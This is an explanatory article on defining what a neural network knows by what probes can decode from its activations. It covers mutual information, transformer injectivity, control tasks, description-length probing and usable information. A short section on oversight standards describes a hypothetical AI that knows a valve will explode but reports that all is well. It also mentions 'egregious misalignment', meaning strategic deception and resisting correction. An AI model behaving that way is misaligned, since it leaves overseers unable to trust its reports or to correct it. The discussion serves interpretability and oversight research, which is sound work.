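# Defining what a neural network knows by what can be decoded from it

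## Knowledge as what can be read from a network's activations

Under a decodability definition of knowledge, an artificial neural network knows a fact if a second program can recover that fact from the numbers the network computes internally. Researchers who study the insides of AI systems rely on some version of this definition when they report that a language model represents the grammar of a sentence or knows a statement is false. Much of the definition's appeal is that it turns a vague question into an experiment. Its main difficulty is that if the second program can be arbitrarily powerful, the network counts as knowing everything that follows from its input, including facts that no person or computer could work out.

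### Activations, probes and reporters

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and computes another list from it. The numbers that the internal layers compute for an input are the network's activations. Activations change from one input to the next, unlike the network's weights, which stay fixed after training adjusts them.

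One layer of a language model produces hundreds or thousands of activations for each word, and none of them is labeled. To find out whether they contain, for instance, the grammatical number of the subject, a researcher trains a probe, a separate model that predicts a chosen fact from the activations. She runs sentences for which she already has the right answer through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains the probe to predict the answers from them, leaving the network unchanged. Then she tests the probe on sentences that she held back.

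*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines the probe as a function g that maps a list of d numbers to one of a set of labels, and measures how well the activations encode the property by the probe's accuracy on the held-back examples. The usual choice is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fitted weight and adds up the results. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe linear probes as a test of whether a property is linearly accessible, and probes with nonlinear layers as a test for less direct forms of storage.

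A reporter is a probe that answers questions, possibly in ordinary language. The term comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), who start from a model that predicts what a camera will show. They add a second output, the reporter, which shares the model's internal computation and answers questions about what is actually happening in the scene. They want it to reveal facts that the predicted picture doesn't show, such as that someone has tampered with the camera. They write that the model "knows" these facts, with the word in quotation marks, and a definition of knowledge has to specify when the word applies literally.

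### The definition

Let M be a network, x an input, h(x) M's activations at a chosen layer, and Z(x) the correct answer to some question about x. Let G be the probe family, the set of functions allowed as probes. Then M knows Z at layer h, relative to G, if some function g in G gives g(h(x)) = Z(x) for nearly all inputs x, meaning with probability at least 1 − ε when x is drawn from a fixed distribution, where ε is a small fixed tolerance.

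The definition requires many inputs because, for any single input, there is always a probe that ignores the activations and outputs a correct answer built into it. A probe has to use the activations only when the correct answer varies across inputs.

What the network counts as knowing then depends on G. If G contains only constant functions, the network knows almost nothing, and if G contains every function, the result is unrestricted decodability. There is a serious argument for allowing every function, because if the aim is to measure what the activations contain, any limit on the probe looks like a flaw in the measurement. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, report that researchers disagree about this. Some want minimal probes, so that a probe's success reflects the activations, and others want the most expressive probe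 possible, because a weak one underestimates the information present.

### Mutual information and the data-processing inequality

Claude Shannon's information theory gives the unrestricted version a mathematical form. The entropy H(Z) of an uncertain quantity is, roughly, the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions that it takes to pin the quantity down: one for a fair coin, three for a card drawn from eight. The conditional entropy H(Z|Y) is the average number that remain after one has seen Y. Mutual information is the difference between them:

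I(Y;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|Y)

The mutual information between Y and Z is zero when they are independent. When Y fully determines Z, H(Z|Y) is zero and the mutual information reaches its maximum, H(Z). The formula ignores the computation needed to infer Z from Y, so the mutual information is the same whether an observer would need a second to do it or longer than the age of the universe.

An unrestricted probe can be any function from activations to answers. A perfect unrestricted probe exists exactly when the activations have the maximum mutual information with the answer. In that case each list of activations occurs with only one answer, so some function maps every list to its correct answer.

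The data-processing inequality limits what a network can add to the information in its input. If one program computes Y from X, and another computes W from Y alone, then I(X;Y) ≥ I(X;W), meaning that W has no more information about X than Y has. The same holds for a fact about the input as the network processes it layer by layer. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) concludes that a feature decodable at a later stage is also decodable at an earlier one. An unrestricted probe could therefore skip the network and decode the feature from the raw input. With such a probe, the definition attributes no more knowledge to the network than to the stored input, even if the network takes fifty layers to work out an answer.

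Limited probes behave differently. Spiridonov and colleagues describe an experiment in which Alain and Bengio trained a linear classifier on each layer of deep image-recognition networks. The correct class was easier to separate in deeper layers. The layers could not have added information about the picture, so they must have rearranged the existing information into a form that a linear probe can read. Much of what we would call the network's achievement is this rearrangement, which mutual information does not measure.

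### Networks that lose nothing

Suppose that two different inputs never produce the same activations. Then h is injective, so it has an inverse, h⁻¹, that maps the activations back to the input. Take any function f of the input and define a probe by g(a) = f(h⁻¹(a)). Then g(h(x)) = f(h⁻¹(h(x))) = f(x) for every x. The probe reconstructs the input and computes f itself. This works for any f, so under this definition the network knows every function of its input.

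Let x be a sentence that names a country, and f(x) the capital of that country. An unrestricted probe can recover the country's name from the network's activations and then find the capital in a lookup table stored in the probe. The capital then counts as something the network knows, even though the network never learned it.

The premise is realistic for language models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers, the usual design for such models, are injective with probability one. For any two different prompts, the distance between the resulting activations is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. The paper gives a setting of the weights for which the two prompts produce different activations, so the distance is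 not zero everywhere. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore fall outside the measure-zero set with probability one, and they remain outside it after any finite number of training steps.

Nikolaou and colleagues also tested real models with 100,000 prompts, or about five billion pairs. No two prompts gave the same activations at the last word in any model or layer they examined. The proof treats activations as real numbers, but computers store them with finite precision, a caveat that *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) repeats. Nikolaou and colleagues still found no collisions when they made the arithmetic coarser by storing the weights in four or eight bits.

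Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm for recovering the text from the activations. In these models the activations at a given position depend only on the text up to that position, so the algorithm can work through the prompt one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. At each position it tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed activations, then moves to the next. A prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of size V takes at most T × V trials. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, fed to the small language model GPT-2 Small, the algorithm recovered every token correctly, in 28 seconds on average. It needs the activations at every position. Recovery from the last position alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method for it to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise describes the general problem as having one correct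 answer that is difficult to compute efficiently.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails on such a model, the cause is not missing information. But if the activations contain every function of the prompt, as the same theorem implies, then a successful probe does not by itself show that the model has understood the information rather than merely received it.

Other designs lose information. Spiridonov and colleagues took nine convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, and measured how much of a layer's input a linear decoder could reconstruct from its output. In seven of the nine, the share of variance recovered fell from about 1.0 at the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last, excluding layers that process one pixel position at a time. Larger decoders recovered more, so these figures are lower bounds on the information that remains. But some of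 the loss is permanent, because such networks commonly set every negative number to zero. Under a definition of knowledge that allows any decoder, these networks would not count as knowing everything, but they would still count as knowing whatever the remaining information determines.

### Factoring 8051

The problem is easiest to see in a network that copies its input unchanged from layer to layer, so that h(x) = x. Let each input be a product of two primes, and let Z(x) be that pair of primes. When the input is 8051, the network's activations are the thirteen binary digits 1111101110011. A probe can reassemble the number from these digits and try dividing it by each prime in turn until it reaches 83, which divides it exactly and gives 97. The same procedure works for every other product, so under unrestricted decodability the network knows the factors of its input.

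Suppose a second network has been trained to factor, and its last internal layer contains the digits of 83 and 97. A probe only has to read them. Unrestricted decodability counts both this network and the copier as knowing the factors, and mutual information assigns both the same number of bits. Yet only the second network would save someone who needed the factors from having to do the factoring.

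With four-digit numbers, the difference is a fraction of a second of computation. If N instead has 2,048 bits, or about 617 decimal digits, it still has exactly one pair of prime factors, so H(Z|N) is still zero and the mutual information is still at its maximum. But trial division could now require about 2¹⁰²⁴ attempts, a 309-digit number. Far better methods exist, but no publicly known method is feasible at this size on a classical (non-quantum) computer. The factors are computationally hidden information, meaning that N determines them but no known feasible computation recovers them.

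The definition allows any function as a decoder, including the one that maps each number N to its factors, whether or not anyone can run it. A network that only copies a 2,048-bit N into its activations therefore counts as knowing N's factors, as does a sheet of paper with N printed on it.

Barez and colleagues distinguish properties that are computable from a network's activations from properties that are encoded in them. The factors are only computable from the copier's activations, but they are encoded in the factoring network's. Even a linear probe computes a weighted sum, so applying this distinction requires deciding how much a probe may compute before attributing the result to the probe rather than the network.

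### Flint's argument that mutual information is not knowledge

Alex Flint reached a related conclusion in work that was not about neural networks. In the series of posts *The accumulation of knowledge*, Flint (2021) asks what it means, at the level of physics, for knowledge to accumulate in one region of a closed system. Mutual information between the region and its surroundings is an attractive candidate because it applies however the knowledge is stored. Flint imagines a computer in a shipping container that uses a camera to search for an object and records its location. Over many runs with the object in different places, the mutual information between the computer and the location increases, as it should.

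But the light that reaches the camera also strikes the computer's metal case. Each photon may excite an electron or break a chemical bond there, and over time the microscopic state of the case also acquires information about the object's location. If mutual information is knowledge, the case may know where the object is, just as the computer does.

Mutual information also misses some cases of learning. A computer that examines its own processor with an electron microscope and draws a circuit diagram is plainly learning something, but its mutual information with itself already equalled its entropy before it began, so the measure registers no gain. A rock has full information about itself in the same sense. Flint concludes that information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, since mutual information doesn't capture whether the information is useful and accessible. A later post in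 the series, *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, asks what distinguishes an object inscribed with instructions for advanced technology from an ordinary rock, or from a camera that has been recording the cosmos since the universe began.

One reply to the example of the case is that countless other things also leave marks on the metal, so an observer who doesn't know about them sees mostly noise. If each bit of a message is flipped or kept according to a coin toss that nobody recorded, the result has no mutual information with the message. Similarly, given realistic uncertainty about everything else that hit the case, its marks might carry little information about the object. The factoring example is a cleaner objection because this reply doesn't apply to it. The copier's activations contain no noise, and their mutual information with the factors is complete.

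One can also defend mutual information as a starting point and define richer kinds of knowledge by whether the information helps a system reach a goal. That seems reasonable, but anyone who takes this position concedes Flint's point and still has to define what a goal is.

### A standard that depends on the word "knows"

The definition matters in practice when a rule for AI systems refers to what they know. In *My research methodology*, Christiano aims to find training methods for which no one can tell a plausible story that ends in "egregious misalignment", his term for an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. This aim covers the worst case, but only for deliberate failures, not for every accident. A natural standard based on it would forbid an AI from taking any action it knows to be catastrophic. The standard would exclude disasters the AI had no means of foreseeing,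 which gives it a chance of being met.

Over-attribution, crediting a network with facts it does not know, can make the standard impossible for a useful AI to meet. Suppose that an AI controls a valve in a chemical plant and that its input includes a 2,048-bit product of two primes. An adversary has rigged the plant so that opening the valve causes an explosion exactly when the smaller prime ends in 3. The input determines whether opening the valve is safe, so under unrestricted decodability the AI knows whether it is. If the AI opens the valve when the prime ends in 3, it violates the standard, and no training could have prevented this, because nobody has a feasible way to find the digit. An AI that never opened the valve would comply but would be useless, and Christiano rejects methods that leave an AI either uncompetitive or misaligned.

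Under-attribution, failing to credit a network with facts it does know, lets through the deceptive systems that the standard was meant to catch. If the only permitted probe reads the AI's final answer, an AI that has worked out that the valve will explode but answers that all is well counts as ignorant, and the standard allows it to go ahead.

The same problem affects plans for supervising AI. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano looks for a question-answering system that is better informed than any particular simpler computation. If a program that copies N counts as knowing the factors of N, no feasible supervisor is better informed than that program.

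One proposed fix to the definition is to limit the probe, either to linear functions or to short, fast programs. A related option is to count only usable information, meaning what an observer restricted to a given set of predictors can extract. A linear probe can read 83 and 97 from the factoring network, but it cannot factor the number the copier holds. Another fix is to subtract a baseline, such as the same probe's score on the raw input or on a network with random weights. The probe scores the same on the copier as on the raw input, so subtracting the raw-input score leaves the copier with zero.

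The remaining repair is to require that the network use the decoded information, which can be tested by changing that information inside the network and seeing whether its behaviour changes. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that this is needed because probing can establish that information is probably present, but not that it serves any function in producing the output. *Probing artificial neural networks* adds that a probe without limits doesn't guarantee that the system could use the feature.

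Each of these repairs removes the copier's credit for the factors, but each can also withhold credit that a network deserves. A network might hold the factors in a scrambled form that its later layers can decode but a linear probe cannot. Subtracting the score on the raw input would imply that the copier does not know even N. A network that had worked out both factors but did not use them would fail a test of causal use.

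## Parts of speech in BERT: what a stronger probe shows

In 2019 and 2020, computational linguists encountered the problem with unrestricted decodability while probing language models for grammar. One standard test was part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word in a sentence as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. The right tag can depend on context, as with "blind", which is an adjective in "love is blind" and a verb in "greed can blind love". ELMo and BERT, two language models from 2018, compute a list of activations for each word that also reflects the words around it. Probes could predict the tag from ELMo's activations with about 97% accuracy, but researchers disagreed about whether the model or the probe was responsible for that accuracy.

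### Random tags as a control

A probe can do well at tagging even if the activations contain no grammar. Many English words nearly always have the same tag, so a probe can identify the word from the activations and output its usual tag, which the probe itself learned during training.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how well a probe can memorize a tag for each word. They gave every distinct word a random tag, drawn at about the same frequencies as the real tags, and kept it the same in every sentence. If "cat" drew the tag for past-tense verbs, it kept that tag wherever it appeared. They call this a control task. The network cannot have learned these tags from ordinary text, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

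The probes were trained on nearly 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which each word is labeled with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. Their inputs were activations from the first layer of ELMo. Some probes were linear, and others were multilayer probes, which are small neural networks with hidden units between the activations and the prediction.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
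|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 weighted sums | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

With 1,000 hidden units, the multilayer probe beat the linear one by a tenth of a point on the real tags and by more than 21 points on the random ones. Nearly all of its extra capacity went into memorizing the random tags. Cutting the hidden units to 10 barely lowered accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to constrain a probe, hardly changed the result.

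Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes there use it as a shortcut.

Random tags are a good test of the decodability definition. Each tag is a fixed function of the word, so if the activations identify the word, some probe can recover its tag perfectly. ELMo therefore counts as knowing tags that researchers made up after it was trained, if the definition allows any probe.

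### The argument for the strongest probe

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers should use the most powerful probe they can train. They treat probing as an attempt to estimate the mutual information between a word's tag, T, and the activations for that word, R, which is I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R).

Nobody can compute H(T|R) directly, but any probe gives an upper bound on it. A probe q assigns a probability to each possible tag, and the average of −log₂ q(correct tag) is its cross-entropy, H_q(T|R). This exceeds H(T|R) by an amount that measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and the amount is never negative. Therefore

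I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

A better probe brings the right-hand side closer to the true value, so a weak probe gives a worse estimate. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a successful probe shows that the representation encodes grammar or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because a measure of information does not distinguish the two.

The next step assumes that BERT, taken as a function from sentences to activations, is injective. The data-processing inequality then applies in both directions:

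I(T;S) ≥ I(T;BERT(S)) ≥ I(T;BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T;S)

The first inequality holds because BERT computes the activations from the sentence, and the second because the inverse computes the sentence from the activations. The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal. The activations therefore hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, whatever BERT has learned. A perfect probe would measure the same amount of information in BERT's activations, in those of any other injective network, and in the text itself. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that probing with perfect probes can teach us about language but not about the representations.

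They also object to control tasks. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in the training data, so choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing probes that memorize badly, even though knowing a language includes having memorized its words.

The two sides interpreted the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang's multilayer probe often mislabeled singular proper nouns ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plurals. They suspected that the probe was combining clues into a rule of its own, which would make it reflect the network less faithfully. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the multilayer probe makes fewer errors overall, so it is less likely to mislead. Their reply is right if the aim is to estimate information, but a more accurate probe doesn't help show which distinctions the network had already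 made if the probe makes those distinctions itself.

### How much BERT added

Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's score with those of two representations that ignore the surrounding sentence. fastText assigns each word a list of numbers learned from its use in text, while a one-hot representation records only which word it is. They defined the gain as the uncertainty about the tag given the simpler representation, minus the uncertainty given BERT's activations. They tested a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 multilayer probes and kept the best.

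English part-of-speech tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits. BERT's activations left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.39 for fastText and 0.64 for the one-hot representation. BERT's gain over fastText was thus 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy. Across the eleven languages, this gain ranged from −4.2% in Turkish to 8.8% in Korean, and it was positive in only five. BERT's gain over the one-hot representation was positive in every language, ranging from 6.9% to 31.4%. Context matters more for predicting the grammatical relation between two words. On that task, BERT beat fastText in all eleven languages, but the largest gain, in English, was only 12.2%.

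On the paper's assumptions, a negative gain should be impossible, because BERT's activations identify the word and so contain everything that a fixed vector for that word could contain. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative values to limited training data, which made the tags harder to learn from BERT's activations than from fastText. A perfect probe would also do equally well on the two simpler representations, as long as fastText gives different words different vectors, yet in English the real probes' results differed by a quarter of a bit. Even the strongest probes the team could train were therefore measuring how easily they could extract the tags. The researchers ask the field to study "ease of extraction" instead of information, but they leave open how to define it.

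### Injectivity as a theorem

In 2020 the argument for injectivity was that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many lists of real numbers, so two sentences seemed infinitely unlikely to produce the same list. This argument is incomplete because a network doesn't assign its activations at random. For example, a network that ignored the last word of every sentence would produce the same activations for any two sentences that differ only in that word.

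In 2025, Nikolaou and colleagues replaced this argument with their theorem. They assume a decoder-only transformer, the design behind GPT-style models, in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The vocabulary and maximum prompt length must be finite, and the functions inside the network must be smooth. The starting weights must come from a continuous distribution, and training must consist of finitely many gradient descent steps with sizes between 0 and 1.

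The weights that the proof uses to separate two prompts depend on where the prompts differ. If they differ in the last token, the weights can suppress the rest of the network so that the final activations depend only on that token and its position. If they differ earlier, the weights can make an attention head, the component that moves information between positions, copy the first differing token to the end. Training preserves the separation because a gradient step can stretch or bend the space of weights but, outside a set of measure zero, cannot flatten a region with volume into the zero-volume set where collisions occur. Someone could still build a collision by hand, for example by giving two tokens identical starting vectors.

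The theorem does not cover BERT, the network that started the argument, because each position in BERT also receives information from later words. It does cover decoder-only models, the design of most later language models, though in a slightly different form. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that the activations at a single word in BERT identify the whole sentence. In a decoder-only model, only the activations at the last word are sure to do so, since the activations at "love" are the same in "love is blind" and "love is kind".

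Besides comparing random prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues searched for collisions where they seemed most likely. They took the ten prompts whose final activations were closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results, more than 343 billion pairs per model by their count. They found no collisions in GPT-2 Small or in Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google. Among the random prompts, the smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.620 at the last. The threshold for a collision was 0.000001.

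Their inversion algorithm is fast because it uses gradients to try likely tokens first. With a random order, the average time on GPT-2 Small rose from 28 seconds to about 3,890 seconds.

In the factoring example, excluding probes that nobody could run was enough. That limit doesn't help with grammar, because a feasible program can recover the sentence from the activations and then run an ordinary tagger on it. Separating what the network has computed from what the probe adds requires a much tighter restriction than feasibility.

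### What finite precision changes

The caveat about finite precision applies to training as well. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, points out that a computer can store only a finite grid of weights, so the argument that training avoids a set of measure zero no longer strictly applies. Whether two prompts stay distinct then depends on how far apart their activations are. If m is the smallest distance between the activations of any two prompts in a set, then errors smaller than m/2 cannot make any of them coincide. For a layer with d activations, rounding each to the nearest multiple of δ therefore keeps the prompts distinct whenever δ < m/√d.

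Von Strauss tested this on models from the Llama and Qwen families, with prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts. Rounding the activations to 8 bits caused no collisions. At 4 bits, which leaves about 16 possible values for each number, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in its deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights instead of the activations. Rounding the weights produces a slightly different network whose activations can still take finely spaced values, whereas rounding the activations can make nearby activations identical.

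Some long prompts must collide. The last position in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations, which at the usual 16 bits each can hold at most 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits to specify. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens, well within the model's limit, there are more possible prompts than possible combinations of activations at that position. Most of those prompts are gibberish, and a collision destroys grammatical information only if the merged prompts differ in grammar. For ordinary sentences, the conclusion of Pimentel and colleagues still holds if "exactly" is changed to "almost exactly".

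### Keeping the probe small

One reply is to allow only very simple probes, usually linear ones. This is reasonable because later layers also begin by taking weighted sums, so they could easily use whatever a linear probe can decode.

Limiting probes to linear functions is harder to justify. Hewitt and Liang also probed for the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. A multilayer probe got 92.3% of these right, against 89.0% for a bilinear probe, the nearest equivalent of a linear one for pairs of words. They took this to suggest that the simpler probe misses some information about sentence structure. But the multilayer probe did even better on the control task, at 93.0%, so its selectivity was negative.

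Even a simple probe can memorize, since the linear probe learned 71.2% of the random tags. Limiting it to ten weighted sums raised its selectivity by seven points and lowered its accuracy by 0.2, and the definition of selectivity gives no way to decide whether the gain justifies the loss. The number of layers is no better as a measure of simplicity because, as Pimentel and colleagues note, a probe with one hidden layer can represent practically any function if the layer is wide enough.

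Selectivity can also conflict with other tests. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) compared two conventional probes with a method that prompts the language model for the answer. Prompting was the least selective of the three, but another experiment in the paper showed the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that a representation cannot encode random labels, so any success on them must come from the probe. Injectivity makes that assumption doubtful, because activations that identify the word also determine its random label. The random labels are only harder to extract than real grammar, and how much harder depends on the probe.

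### Measuring effort in bits

The other reply is to allow a large probe but penalize its complexity. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations for a text, but only Alice has the tags. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. A probe helps because a tag takes only −log₂ p bits to send if the probe gives it probability p. But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the message must also include the information he needs to reproduce it. The total length of the message is the description length of the tags given the activations.

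They calculate it in two ways. In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights along with the tags, using few bits for weights whose exact values hardly matter. In the online code, she never sends the probe. She sends the first 0.1% of the tags without any model, she and Bob both train the same probe on those tags, and she uses it to compress the next batch. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the tags. The message is short if the probe can learn the regularity from a few examples.

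Voita and Titov measured description length for ELMo on the same control task, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's first layer, the probe's accuracy was 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones, which looks like a small difference. But the variational code needed 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones, and the online code needed 96 and 515. When they repeated the comparison with ten probe designs, description length was stable while accuracy varied.

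This is a better measure than accuracy with a hand-picked limit on the probe, but it still has arbitrary parts. Whatever Alice and Bob agree on in advance doesn't count toward the length of the message. For the variational code, that includes the design of the probe and a prior, which is the set of probabilities they assign to the probe's possible weights before seeing any tags. For the online code, it includes the starting weights, the training procedure and the sizes of the batches. If they agreed beforehand on a program that recovers the sentence and tags it, the tags would take few bits to send for any network that the program can invert. The measure also depends on the amount of data, because the probe only has to be conveyed once and its share of the message shrinks as the text gets longer. With enough text and a flexible enough probe, the number of bits per tag approaches H(T|R), and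 the measure reduces to plain mutual information again.

Description length also leaves out running time. Trial division takes only a few lines of code, so judged by program length alone, the factors of a 2,048-bit number would be easy to extract from its digits. Voita and Titov's probes avoid this problem only because a network of fixed size does a fixed amount of computation for each tag.

Selectivity and description length can also rank layers differently. Encoding the real tags takes 85 kilobits with ELMo's first layer and 103 with its second, so the first represents parts of speech better by description length, but selectivity is higher on the second. Selectivity subtracts accuracy on random tags from accuracy on real ones, and the equivalent difference in description length also favours the second layer, at 509 kilobits to 385. The ranking depends on whether ease of memorizing should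 count against a layer, which cannot be determined from either measure.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not settled on either reply. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) still uses Hewitt and Liang's method, assigning a random part of speech to each word in a dataset of African languages. In 2026, Spiridonov and colleagues found the field divided. They treat their own results as relative to the decoder, not as a measure of information itself.

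Their experiments suggest that comparisons between networks may depend less on the choice of decoder than absolute scores do. They tested whether trained or random weights preserved more of the input to each of 20 layers in image-recognition networks. The linear decoder and the widest decoder gave the same result for 18 of the layers. These experiments measured image reconstruction, and no similar check has settled whether the same is true for grammar.

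*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) reverses the direction of probing, because a decoding score shows that information is available but not how much it shapes the activations. In one speech model, a probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but that does not mean the speaker matters more to the representation. The paper also repeats the old concern that a probe for grammatical categories may be relying on the identity of the word. Conditional probing addresses this by measuring what the activations add when the probe already has the word.

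Shen and colleagues instead predict the activations from a list of known features, including the word's fastText vector, its part of speech and its place in the sentence's structure. They then remove one group of features and measure how much more of the variation in the activations goes unexplained. In the text and speech models they studied, including BERT, grammatical features explained some of the variation that the words alone did not.

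This result is better evidence than a high tagging score that BERT's activations reflect grammar as such, because a lookup table from words to tags could not produce it. The method is also partly arbitrary, since it weights each feature by how much of the variation that feature explains, and a network might rely heavily on a feature that explains very little. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method only observes the network and cannot establish what role a feature plays in its computations.

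## An encrypted message: counting only usable information

Suppose a commander wants to send her officer a one-bit order M, where 1 means attack and 0 means wait. They share a secret key K, the result of a coin toss. She sends the ciphertext C = M XOR K, where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. The officer computes C XOR K to recover M. Decrypting adds no Shannon information, because C and K together already determine M, so H(M|C,K) is already zero. But he can't act on the order until he has decrypted it.

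Here the work is trivial, but with modern ciphers it can be infeasible. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) consider RSA, a cipher with a public key that anyone may use to encrypt. With unlimited computation, anyone could work out the text from the ciphertext, so the text and ciphertext have the same mutual information with, for instance, the topic of the message. But the text is much more useful to any person or program that has to guess the topic. Xu, Zhao and colleagues propose counting only the information that an observer with limited computing power can use, which gives one precise meaning to "ease of extraction".

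### The definition

Let V be a predictive family, a set of functions that each take an observation x and return a probability for every possible value of Y. This is a probe family whose members output probabilities. V must also allow an observer to ignore x: if some function in V ever outputs a given set of probabilities, another must output that same set for every input, including the empty input ∅. Then

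H_V(Y|X) = inf E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

H_V(Y) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](y)]

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

where f[x](y) is the probability that f gives to the correct answer y after seeing x, and the infimum (inf) is the lowest average loss that functions in V can reach or approach. A function that always gives the correct answer probability 1 has a loss of zero, and one that always gives it probability ½ has a loss of one bit. I_V(X→Y) is the V-information from X to Y, or usable information. It is never negative, because the observer can always ignore X.

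The loss is the cross-entropy that Pimentel and colleagues used in 2020, but they counted any excess over Shannon's H(T|R) as error. Xu and colleagues count the excess that remains with the best function in V as part of what they want to measure.

If V contains every function, the best one outputs the true probabilities, so V-information equals mutual information. A smaller family can also reach that value if it contains both the true probabilities of Y given X and the overall frequencies of Y. If V contains only functions that ignore their input, V-information is zero. Between these extremes, with linear predictions and fixed Gaussian noise, V-information is the amount of variance in Y that a linear regression on X explains.

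### One bit, before and after a layer

The commander's cipher shows how much the choice of predictor family matters. Let M be a fair bit, so that C and K are independent fair bits and M = C XOR K. Let V be the linear family, in which a predictor computes a score s = w₁C + w₂K + b and assigns probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) to M = 1.

| C | K | M | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | b + w₂ |
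| 1 | 0 | 1 | b + w₁ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | b + w₁ + w₂ |

The loss is log₂(1 + eˢ) when M is 0 and log₂(1 + e⁻ˢ) when M is 1, so the average loss is the average of log₂(1 + eᵗ) over the four rows, where t is the score in the first and last rows and the negative of the score in the middle rows. The four values of t add up to zero whatever the weights are. Since log₂(1 + eᵗ) curves upward, its average over them is at least its value at zero, which is one bit. A predictor that always answers 50% achieves this minimum, so H_V(M|C,K) = H_V(M) = 1. The linear family therefore gets 0 bits about M from the ciphertext and the key, while the mutual information between M and the pair is 1 bit.

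Now let a network layer compute two activations, u = max(0, C + K) and v = max(0, C + K − 1). The combination u − 2v is 1 when exactly one of C and K is 1, and 0 otherwise, so it equals M. A linear predictor with the score 20(u − 2v − ½) has a loss of about 0.00007 bits, and replacing 20 with a large enough number brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The V-information from the layer to M is therefore 1 bit.

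The layer has increased usable information from 0 bits to 1. The data-processing inequality rules out such an increase for mutual information, because anyone who has the input can run the layer themselves. An observer limited to V can do this only if V also contains, for every f in V, the function that runs the layer and then applies f. The linear family doesn't meet this condition, because no linear function computes XOR.

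The inequality holds again for a family that does meet this condition, such as the set of all feasible programs. This is why feasibility was too loose a limit for grammar. V has to be too weak to repeat the network's computation.

Xu and colleagues point out that V-information, unlike mutual information, depends on direction. Cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If X is the input to such a function, Y is its output, and V contains only feasible predictors, I_V(X→Y) can be far larger than I_V(Y→X). Multiplying large primes is believed to be such a function, so under this choice of V, the AI that controlled the rigged valve would not count as knowing that the valve was dangerous.

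Xu and colleagues also tested the measure on videos of two digits moving by fixed rules. Every pair of frames had the same mutual information, so it couldn't be used to recover their order. With an image-predicting network as V, usable information generally fell as frames got further apart, and it was enough to recover their order when they were fewer than nine frames apart.

### Estimating it from examples

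Mutual information is notoriously hard to estimate from samples when the data have many dimensions. Limiting V makes the problem easier. The empirical estimate, Î_V, is the V-information calculated on n examples, using whichever functions in V fit those examples best. If log f[x](y) always lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4R + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/n)

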